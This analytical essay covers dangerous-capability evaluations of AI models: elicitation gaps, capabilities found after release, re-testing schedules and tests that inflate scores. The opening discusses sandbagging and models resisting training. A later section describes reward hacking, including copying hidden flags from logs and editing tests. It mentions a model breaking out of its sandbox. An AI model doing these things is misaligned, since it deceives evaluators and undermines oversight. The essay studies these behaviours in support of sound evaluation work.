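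It is less certain how likely such a model is today. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues judged that frontier models already had many of the abilities that sandbagging requires. Models showed some awareness of when they were being tested, sometimes behaved differently in tests, and could lower their scores to match those of a weaker system. Taylor and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to sandbag without basic monitoring detecting it, but warned that this monitoring is fragile. Niyigaba and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed without being told to, though in settings that researchers had constructed. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can be trained to resist reinforcement learning, and that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about resisting it when they know enough about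 their training.

A model can recognise a test without failing it on purpose. Larch would almost certainly recognise a capture-the-flag exercise as a test, because real computers don't contain strings planted to show that an exercise has been solved, but it may try just as hard anyway. If it holds back because the exercise looks like a test, fine-tuning on a few of the 40 exercises would train against that reaction directly, since those exercises look like tests too.

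## Published verdicts compared with what was found later

Researchers who study elicitation usually test a model twice themselves, first with a weak set-up and then with a strong one. Outsiders may also test a model months after a verdict on it is published, and elicit more capability than the original evaluators did. If this happens often, and the later results are the kind that would change a verdict, future verdicts deserve less trust.

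A case of late discovery should meet four conditions:

1. Someone published a dated finding about what a model could do.
2. A later result exceeded it.
3. Both results came from the same weights.
4. The cause of the difference is known, such as a new scaffold or a larger token budget.

Loose comparisons often mix results from models with different weights, as Palisade Research did when it compared its hacking agent with Google DeepMind's earlier result. Product names can also make different models look like one. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives OpenAI's scores on a capture-the-flag test as 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The November model had new weights, so these scores don't show one model nearly tripling its score in three months.

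Outsiders can't always check whether the model in use has the same weights as the one that was evaluated. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how companies disclose changes to models already in use, concludes that current practice provides no reliable chain of custody between a published evaluation and the system people use.

### Findings that later results exceeded

The clearest case is GPT-4 Turbo, which scored far higher on one group of Meta's hacking tests when Project Zero ran it in its Naptime scaffold. Project Zero also repeated Meta's original procedure and got a score as low as Meta's. If OpenAI had improved the model in the meantime, that score should have risen too, so the gain probably came from the scaffold. Few later comparisons include this control.

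GPT-5 is a more famous but weaker case. In the system card (a safety document) published with the model on 7 August 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5's hacking ability below the company's High threshold and about level with that of the earlier o3. Eight days later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that GPT-5 had hacked nearly twice as many live targets as their previous agent in the same time. Their company, XBOW, sells automated penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a client's systems.

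The doubling came from replacing a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models with GPT-5 on XBOW's platform, so it measures the effect of changing the model while the scaffold stayed roughly constant. To measure an elicitation gap, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same targets with and without the platform.

XBOW's results cast doubt on OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was no better at hacking than o3. De Moor and Ziegler had little success with o3, but GPT-5 raised their agent's pass rate on an internal benchmark from 55% to 79%. In a single run, the agent using GPT-5 found 70% of the flaws that the older agent had found, while the older agent found only 23% of the flaws found with GPT-5. Two models can score the same in a developer's test and still differ greatly once someone builds good tools around them.

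None of this showed that GPT-5 had reached the High threshold. De Moor and Ziegler said they did not dispute OpenAI's assessment, and OpenAI had warned in its system card that better scaffolding could substantially raise the scores. Irregular, which had also tested the model with OpenAI, judged in *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* that it was not yet a dependable tool for attackers. XBOW had a commercial reason to stress how much its platform added.

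In a third case, the hacking time horizons rose with a larger token budget, although AISI had expected the gap and warned of it when it published the lower figures.

The table sets these three beside candidates that fail one or more of the conditions.

| Model | Published finding | Later result | Delay | Likely cause | Same weights? | Capability threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024: 0.05 out of 1 on tests of finding software flaws | 0.71 in one attempt | 2 months | Better scaffold | Yes | None applied |
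| GPT-5 | August 2025: below High for hacking and level with o3 | Nearly twice as many live targets hacked as XBOW's previous agent | 8 days | Specialised platform, but no test isolates its effect | Presumably | Not shown |
| A recent model in AISI's hacking tests | 2026: 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes | About 4 hours | Months | Larger token budget | Yes | None applied |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025: 76% on capture-the-flag exercises | Found an unknown flaw in widely used web software | About a month | Use by an expert on real software | Presumably | Not shown |
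| Coding agents of early 2026 | Best measured 50% time horizon of about 12 hours | Software projects that would take a person weeks or months | Weeks at most | Very precise instructions | Unclear | None applied |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026: completed one simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and another in none | 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 | About a month | Newer version, perhaps some luck | No | None applied |

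GPT-5.1-Codex-Max found the flaw in React, a software library behind many websites. VentureBeat, citing OpenAI, reports that Andrew MacPherson, a security researcher at Privy, was assessing how well the model could support real vulnerability research when it turned up unexpected behaviour. Finding a flaw in real software is a more realistic achievement than solving an exercise, but it doesn't contradict the 76% score, because nobody had published a finding that the model couldn't do such things. In December 2025, OpenAI assessed the model's successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable at hacking but still below High.

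A claim about older, weaker models has a similar problem. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well as Mythos, though it needed more scaffolding from its user. Perhaps few people had tried to elicit that ability before Mythos made the subject newsworthy. But the comparison doesn't show that an earlier verdict was wrong, because it includes no earlier published finding about the smaller model.

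### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its first evaluation of the model that month. AISI reported that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag exercises and completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

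AISI published new results on 13 May, a date inferred from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete both. Someone who saw only the model's name and the two sets of scores would probably conclude that AISI's first evaluation had missed half of what the model could do.

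But AISI had tested two checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), and McFadyen and colleagues confirm that the May results came from the newer one. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges in both evaluations, so a larger budget doesn't explain the change either. Anthropic's further work on the model is the most likely cause.

Luck may also have contributed. The two versions together completed The Last Ones in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, the newer one would get six or more of those nine successes about 18% of the time. It would get all three Cooling Tower successes about 11% of the time, assuming AISI also gave the older version ten attempts at that test. Luck is less likely to explain both differences than either one alone, but these samples can't rule it out. Running the two versions side by side, with more attempts, would show how much the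 new weights added.

AISI's April wording has held up well. AISI wrote that Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to them. If AISI had concluded that the model couldn't attack industrial systems, the May results would have made that look like a serious elicitation error.

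The change still matters to anyone relying on a verdict because, according to The Decoder, Anthropic also gave the newer version to its partners. Anyone who applied the April scores to that version would have underrated it, and better elicitation in April could not have prevented the mistake. The remedy is to test each new version. *Silent Updates* notes that rules often require disclosure or re-evaluation after a "material change" without specifying how much a model's behaviour must change to qualify. It proposes that a measured change in capability should trigger a new evaluation.

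### Late discoveries in software and mathematics

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a surprise in software that involved no danger. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best model would reach a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor. This was an improvement between models, and the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

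Agents of the time had written a C compiler (a program that turns code in the language C into instructions a computer can run) and moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would each take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' time horizons would suggest. Cotra attributes the better results to unusually precise specifications, and guesses that agents already had a time horizon of more than a hundred hours on such projects.

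METR's time horizons describe the less precisely specified tasks in its own collection, so both observations can be true. A 12-hour horizon is misleading only if someone reads it as a limit on everything the model can do. Anyone basing a safety verdict on a time horizon would have to consider whether an attacker could specify the harmful task as precisely as a programmer can specify a compiler.

Open mathematical problems would be an even better test of late discovery, because a solution can't leak into a model's training data before anyone has found it. The same four conditions would apply. If a newly released model solves an open problem, the most likely explanation is that it is more capable than earlier models. If a model that has been in use for a year solves one, someone has elicited more from it than earlier users did, but the result exceeds a published finding only if someone had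 recorded that the model failed on this problem or similar ones. McFadyen and colleagues came fairly close to measuring this when they found that models did better on FrontierMath with larger token budgets, although those problems have known answers.

### When a developer could not rule an ability out

Developers sometimes avoid the risk of a wrong verdict by declining to give one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of stricter protections meant mainly to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4's clearly better scores on key tests meant it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3.

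Anthropic said its policy required stricter protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if testing showed that the model was below the threshold. It had ruled out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the model was close enough for doubt, but that Anthropic was not claiming to know it was risky.

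The most direct later evidence comes from a randomised trial that began about a month after that decision, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

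Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells with AI, compared with 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

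This counts against a very large effect from ordinary use of the models, but it doesn't show which side of the threshold Opus 4 was on. Participants switched freely between companies' models, so the trial can't give a separate estimate for Opus 4. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants may also have elicited the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

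By contrast, Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that on work done entirely on computers, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with the novices, so the novices were evidently not using all of the models' ability.

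Later evidence has neither confirmed nor refuted the precaution for Opus 4. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk as of February 2026. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and it found that more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

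OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and use a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry while saying it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A month earlier, according to BGR, OpenAI had placed o3 below that threshold. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* found that the new system performed similarly to o3 on OpenAI's tests. Access to tools may have justified some extra caution, but with scores this close, much of the difference in classification must have come from how OpenAI handled its uncertainty.

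Tests have shown more clearly whether precautions about hacking were needed. In December 2025 OpenAI told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in hacking ability. It then tested GPT-5.2-Codex and rated it below High, so the precaution went further than that model's measured ability required.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, its highest level, in a coming model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. Twenty-five days later, after more testing, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person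 guiding each step. OpenAI had slowed the release in the meantime, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The Astra case shows the benefit of admitting doubt early. If OpenAI had treated incomplete evidence as grounds for a "below Critical" verdict in early August, it would have had to reverse that verdict within a month. Astra is not clear evidence of late discovery, though, because the model was unreleased and may still have been in training, so the two assessments may have covered different weights.

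### Why the known cases can't give a rate

*The Elicitation Game* states that researchers have elicited hidden abilities from models in many cases, sometimes long after release. Such cases can't show how often verdicts fail, because people mostly publish surprising results.

Suppose researchers re-test 100 models and find a large gap in five. They publish four of those five results but only five of the other 95, because reports of finding no large gap attract few readers. Four of the nine published re-tests (44%) then show a large gap, although the share among all 100 models was 5%.

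Re-tests that find no improvement are sometimes published, such as METR's comparison of its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. But sceptics had predicted an improvement in that case, so finding none was newsworthy.

Citations can exaggerate the pattern further. *Frontier Lag* cites METR's 2024 work as showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version. But most of the gain in METR's GPT-4 experiment that year came from OpenAI's own training, which most testers of a released model would already have benefited from.

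Selection can also keep cases out of the published record. A company that discovers its released model is more dangerous than it said has reasons to keep quiet, some of them good, such as not telling attackers what to try. Other gaps go undiscovered because nobody tests a model once it has been replaced. The true rate of large gaps could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among published cases.

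The large-budget experiment by McFadyen and colleagues comes closest to avoiding this problem. They ran all six models on the same five benchmarks and published the small gains along with the large ones. They deliberately used simple techniques and regard the results as a lower bound on what someone could elicit. But the experiment gives only a range of score gains, and none of the five benchmarks had a capability threshold for judging whether a gain was large enough to matter.

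To measure reliably how often safety verdicts turn out wrong, researchers would first have to list every verdict from some period, before any re-test results were known. They would draw models from the list at random, obtain the exact weights that were judged, and repeat the original test as Project Zero did. Then they would spend a fixed amount of effort on better elicitation, at a fixed interval after the verdict, and publish every result. The failure rate would be the share of models that crossed the threshold they were originally judged to be below.

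Re-testing published verdicts would require developers' help, because nobody can repeat the original test without knowing how capabilities were elicited. Riegler and colleagues argue that developers should publish capability scores as lower bounds and disclose the elicitation behind them, and that independent testers should get the resources to do elicitation that the developer can't. The study would also have to be large. If 20 randomly chosen re-tests overturned no verdict, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 re-tests, again with none overturning a verdict.

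### Whether a late discovery has overturned a verdict about catastrophe

None of the six entries in the table shows that a model judged safe could in fact cause a catastrophe. Meta's low score for GPT-4 Turbo supported a general claim that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence, and Project Zero removed some of the evidence for that claim without showing that it was false. The GPT-5 entry comes closer because OpenAI had judged the model against its High threshold, but XBOW never tested the model against that threshold. Even reaching High would not have meant that GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe, since High is one level below Critical. OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT Agent reflected a new judgement of nearly the same evidence, and it applied to a new product rather than to o3.

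This record gives some support to past verdicts, since thousands of capable people have had access to these models and some have strong reasons to publicise a failure. The support would be stronger if anyone routinely repeated full threshold assessments on older models. XBOW's customers want to find flaws in their websites, and most benchmark researchers want to compare models, so neither group is likely to check whether a novice with o3 could make a biological weapon.

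When a developer is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold, it increasingly adds safeguards without claiming that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic took this approach with Opus 4, so only a discovery that the model had needed protections stronger than ASL-3 would contradict the company. The remaining inability verdicts mostly concern models that looked clearly too weak, and they should survive more often than verdicts about borderline models would. Their survival so far is therefore weak evidence about a model like Larch if its corrected score turns out to be 22 and the threshold is 24.

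## How the gap grows while a model stays in use

Suppose Larch's testers had found the most it could do on release day, and nobody could have got it to solve more than 14 of the 40 exercises. The verdict could still be wrong a year later, even if nobody had changed the weights. By then someone may have published a better scaffold, the same money may buy more tokens, and Larch may be able to use tools that did not exist during the test.

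Davidson and colleagues concluded from their survey that models already in use will improve as people find and refine techniques. An attacker doesn't have to invent these techniques to use them.

Larch's price should fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of benchmarks, which Ruiloba Portilla estimates falls about 73-fold a year. That estimate follows the cheapest model that reaches the score, which is often a newer, smaller one. Larch itself gets cheaper only through better chips and more efficient software for running models.

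Connected tools can improve a model's answers over time, even when the tools stay the same, because they give it access to new information. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), 12 models predicted the outcomes of events at an early, a middle and a late stage. With research tools, their average error fell from 0.670 to 0.606 as new information appeared, while without tools it stayed near 0.769. If someone publishes a flaw in the water utility's control software, Larch can find the write-up online. The attacker could read it too, so Larch adds only what it can do with the write-up that the attacker couldn't.

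### A forecast of post-training gains

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how fast such gains build up. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, which they wrote for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, is mainly about models whose weights have been published or stolen. They extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues, dated each technique, and expressed its value as a compute-equivalent gain. They counted techniques that used at most 10% of the original training compute and made the model at most 100 times as expensive to run.

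Lifland and colleagues lowered many of the published gains to fit an imagined "average task". Toolformer's gain of more than 20 on its best tasks became 7. They then guessed how well each technique would combine with earlier ones of the same type, and used the guess as an exponent. For tools, a web browser was worth 8, text retrieval 2 and Toolformer 7:

8 × 2^0.2 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16

To combine the five types, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and gave each a smaller exponent than the last:

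total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

By October 2023 their totals were 169 for better training data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a gain of about 45,000, while multiplying them would give about 860 million. The line they fitted through the totals at successive dates rose about tenfold a year. If that rate applied to Larch, after two years Larch would perform on the average task like a model with 100 times its training compute.

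The result depends heavily on the 0.6, which was a guess. With 0.3, the total grows about fourfold a year, and with 0.8 about fortyfold. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the number too seriously. Their data don't follow one model over time, because researchers tested the techniques on many models. Later techniques also often used more computing per attempt. Lifland and colleagues expected returns to diminish on any single model, and thought it practically impossible for such techniques to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

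Later evidence allows a partial check of the forecast. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates the value of training models to reason at length before they answer, as OpenAI did with o1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted a curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's earlier models and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Across several pairs of models, the gain on maths and science tests was equivalent to around 10 times more training compute, with a range from 1 to 100 times. One technique therefore supplied roughly a year's worth of the forecast growth. In Anthropic's models, about half of the gain came from longer thinking rather than from the training. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

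Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, give a reason to doubt the forecast. They collected scores for thousands of fine-tuned open models and estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pre-training compute. If fine-tuning methods improved tenfold a year, models would soon reach scores that had previously taken ten times the compute. But on four of the six benchmarks, the 98th percentile barely changed between periods. It changed somewhat on a test of following instructions, and kept rising in maths, mostly among the models with the most training compute.

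The study by Zhang and colleagues leaves out agent software (scaffolds), which may have improved faster. *RoadmapBench* (2026) compares two scaffolds on long programming tasks and finds a difference of only 0.9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, but 3 to 10 points for weaker models. Both scaffolds are current, so the comparison doesn't measure how much scaffolds have improved since 2024. A proper check would re-test a model from early 2024 every year with the best techniques available, but none of these studies did that. For now, tenfold a year looks plausible for maths and too high for fine-tuning on most other benchmarks. Nobody has checked it on hacking or biological weapons, so it shouldn't determine how long a safety verdict stays valid.

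### Exchanging training compute for test-time compute

If Larch becomes cheaper to run, an attacker can give it more tokens for the same money. To compare that with a better-trained model, we need to know how much test-time compute can substitute for a given amount of training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla estimated that using about 25 (10^1.4) times as much test-time compute can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. The estimate comes from a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and is not necessarily the institute's view.

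Suppose Larch took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and a rival that took 10²⁵ can solve an exercise with two million tokens. At this rate, Larch would need about 50 million. Larch's testers stopped at two million, so they would have recorded a failure. If the cost of running Larch then fell tenfold, the same money would buy ten times the tokens, which has about the same effect as a fivefold increase in training compute (10^(1/1.4) ≈ 5.2).

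Ruiloba Portilla's own example gives a lower rate. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, or 14 (10^1.16) times as many. At that rate, Larch would need about 29 million tokens instead of 50 million.

The rate also varies by task. On a scientific coding benchmark, the larger gpt-oss model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one, while on another test the smaller model gained more. In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), agents optimising computer systems made most of their progress early and then levelled off. On a different group of tasks, two models had similar scores at first, but the scores diverged as the models used more compute.

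Extra test-time compute may make up for less reinforcement learning at a very different rate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses Ord's reading of two OpenAI charts, that matching the benefit of 100 times as much test-time compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. On that reading, a model given a tenth of the reinforcement learning would need only about three times as many tokens to make up for it. Epoch AI finds it hard to draw strong conclusions from this because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis.

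None of these rates holds indefinitely. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations probably can't match one trained with 10²⁷ by running for longer. Extra test-time compute also limits how widely an attacker can use a model. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that the same hardware can run fewer copies at once if each copy needs more computing. A thief with one server might manage a single 50-million-token attempt at a time, while a large company could run thousands.

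### Weights the developer keeps and weights anyone can download

If Larch runs only on its developer's servers and becomes more dangerous than expected, the developer can test it again, block some uses, limit access to customers it has checked, or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

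A verdict on downloadable weights therefore has to cover techniques that don't exist yet and assume that attackers share their work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that once one person has fine-tuned a model for harm, anyone can copy the result. If an expert spends a year turning Larch into a capable hacker and publishes the new weights, a novice can download them in an afternoon. Partly for this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to set more conservative triggers before releasing weights. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that itself releases open-weight models.

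Newer models limit how much this matters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. If scaffolds take three years to improve enough to make Larch dangerous, attackers will probably have downloaded a more capable model long before then. The safety verdict on Larch would have expired, but Larch would add little to the danger. Expiry matters most for an open model that is close to a threshold on release day and has no equally capable open rival.

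Casper and colleagues also discuss staged release, in which a developer offers limited access before publishing the weights. This lets the developer watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. But it can only learn about techniques that people try before the full release.

### A series of short verdicts

Clymer proposes organising the repeated tests that the Redwood Research essay recommends by dividing a changing deployment into periods short enough to treat conditions as fixed. The developer tests the model under conditions at least as favourable to an attacker as those it expects during the period, and issues a verdict for that period only. It then retests with the scaffolds and training methods published in the meantime.

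Suppose Larch's developer tests it every three months and thinks new techniques could add up to three exercises in that time. In January Larch solves 14, so the developer can say it will stay at or below 17 until April. Larch then solves 16 in April, 19 in July and 21 in October. Adding three to the October score gives 24, which is the threshold, so the developer can't issue another verdict and has to add safeguards or restrict access. With yearly tests and the same rate of progress, the developer would have to add 12 exercises to each score. That would have given 26 in January, so the developer couldn't have issued even the first verdict.

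The allowance of three is the weak point, because techniques don't arrive at a steady rate, and one like reasoning training could use up a year's allowance at once. A developer should therefore also re-test when someone publishes a major new technique, even if the next scheduled test isn't due. Some companies set re-testing intervals in their policies but can be vague about the allowance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one policy 25% on this point because the company promised to account for the uncertainty but didn't state its size.

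### How testing effort affects the chance of detection

Regular tests don't help if they are too weak to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It rests on four assumptions:

1. Danger lies on a single scale, y, and testers can order their tests along it.
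2. The tests at each level have a sensitivity, r(y), which is the rate at which they detect that a system has reached that level.
3. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects.
4. Tests never give false alarms.

If the true level has risen to y_t, above the threshold y\*, the chance that the testers have missed the crossing is

P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y\* to y_t

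If the sensitivity k is constant, the chance of a miss is exp(−k(y_t − y\*)). It shrinks as the system moves further past the threshold, and faster with more sensitive tests.

In Bova and colleagues' illustration, danger rises from 0 to 10, by one at each step, and the threshold is 5. They compare two testing programmes, one four times as sensitive as the other. Their results match sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. They then suppose that there is less testing above level 6, where sensitivity drops to 0.1 for both programmes.

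| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when testers detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | almost 0 | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.5 steps |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.09 | just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 1.27 steps |

The chance of 0.41 in the last row is exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)). The delay in that row is shorter than in the second row only because it excludes crossings that testers never detect.

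Bova and colleagues were considering a series of new AI systems, but the arithmetic also applies to a single model whose reachable ability rises as techniques improve. Testing of Larch would decrease if its developer tested it heavily at release and then moved the testers to the next model. If each step took six months, a delay of 1.5 steps would leave Larch above the threshold for nine months before anyone noticed.

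The numbers are only illustrative. Bova and colleagues tried to relate their model to evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, but found it hard to infer a sensitivity from the published results. They also say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. A developer can use the model to see why continued testing beyond the threshold matters, but not to calculate its own chance of missing a crossing.

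### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

One objection is that better scaffolds and cheaper tokens also help defenders. The water utility could use an improved Larch to look for flaws in its own network, then fix any that turn up. Tse and colleagues count this among the benefits of open weights, since defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines without depending on a few companies. Newly published methods also help testers keep their estimates current.

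Better estimates don't make the model less dangerous, though, and defenders reduce the harm only if they act before attackers do. That is most likely when a fix is quick to make and reaches most targets at once, as when a cloud company repairs a service all its customers share. It is less likely when thousands of utilities each have to update old equipment they can't easily switch off. In biology, a technique that helped a novice produce a virus might also help researchers design a vaccine, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to people.

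Defenders also have to find nearly every flaw. Suppose the utility's network has ten flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the utility has a 90% chance of fixing each one in time. If those chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one flaw remains. Raising the chance of each fix to 99% lowers that risk to about 10%. An attacker still has to find the remaining flaw, but a defence that is only as good as the attack may not be enough.

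A developer that keeps the weights private can give defenders a head start by offering them a new scaffold or a less restricted version of the model first. With downloadable weights, attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, and whichever side can use a new technique faster benefits first. Even when defenders keep up, they affect only the last step of Larch's safety case, the one from hacking skill to a city losing its water. If a new scaffold raises Larch's score to 25 exercises, the claim that it can't raise a novice to apprentice level still fails, and the developer needs evidence about the utilities' defences instead.

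## Ways in which tests overstate what a model can do

Larch's score of 14 exercises out of 40 could be too high as well as too low. Larch may have found some of the hidden strings without hacking, or solved exercises whose real counterparts it would fail. If so, a developer who corrected only for weak elicitation would judge Larch more dangerous than it is.

### Cheating and leaked answers

A marking program usually checks only the result, not how the model got it. Suppose whoever built one of the exercises left a copy of the hidden string in a log file. Larch searches the disk, finds the log and submits the string, and the program marks the exercise as solved. A coding agent can do something similar by editing the test its code has to pass. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, and training by reward can encourage it by reinforcing any shortcut that earns the reward.

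METR looks for reward hacks in its time-horizon runs with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before it settles the scores. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that it has improved the automated monitors that catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. METR doesn't give a cheating rate in either place. One small measurement comes from Project Zero, which removed an unintended easy solution from Meta's hacking tests and found that GPT-4 Turbo's score in Naptime fell by only 0.04.

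Test answers can also leak into a model's training data, so the model may answer from memory. In Turtayev and colleagues' check on GPT-4o, as few as two correct answers may have come from memory.

Testers can remove both kinds of error once they find them. If Larch copied one string from a log and remembered another, its score drops to 12, but those two exercises count as untested rather than failed, since Larch might have solved them without those shortcuts. A model that breaks out of its isolated environment to read an answer hasn't solved the exercise, but it has shown a hacking ability that may matter more.

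### Tasks that a program can mark

Automatic grading can inflate scores even when nobody cheats. METR points out in its note on the limits of time horizons that any task a program can grade can also serve as a training environment. Developers train heavily on such tasks, so a benchmark tends to overestimate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the training tasks.

Automatic tests also check only part of what people want from the work. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, for poor quality or broken conventions. METR likewise found that agents score substantially lower when it grades their work as a whole.

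An attacker doesn't care whether code follows a project's conventions, so the maintainers' objections are weak evidence about a model's hacking ability. The training advantage matters more for Larch. Its threshold of 24 is the average score of human apprentices, who may never have seen this kind of exercise, while Larch may have practised on thousands. Larch could therefore reach 24 and still be worse than an apprentice at breaking into a real water utility.

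### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's tests in November 2026 with much longer tasks and with some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon on the largely checkable tasks is still doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did worse on the judgement tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

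Models are also improving at tasks that require judgement. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. But there are only a few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

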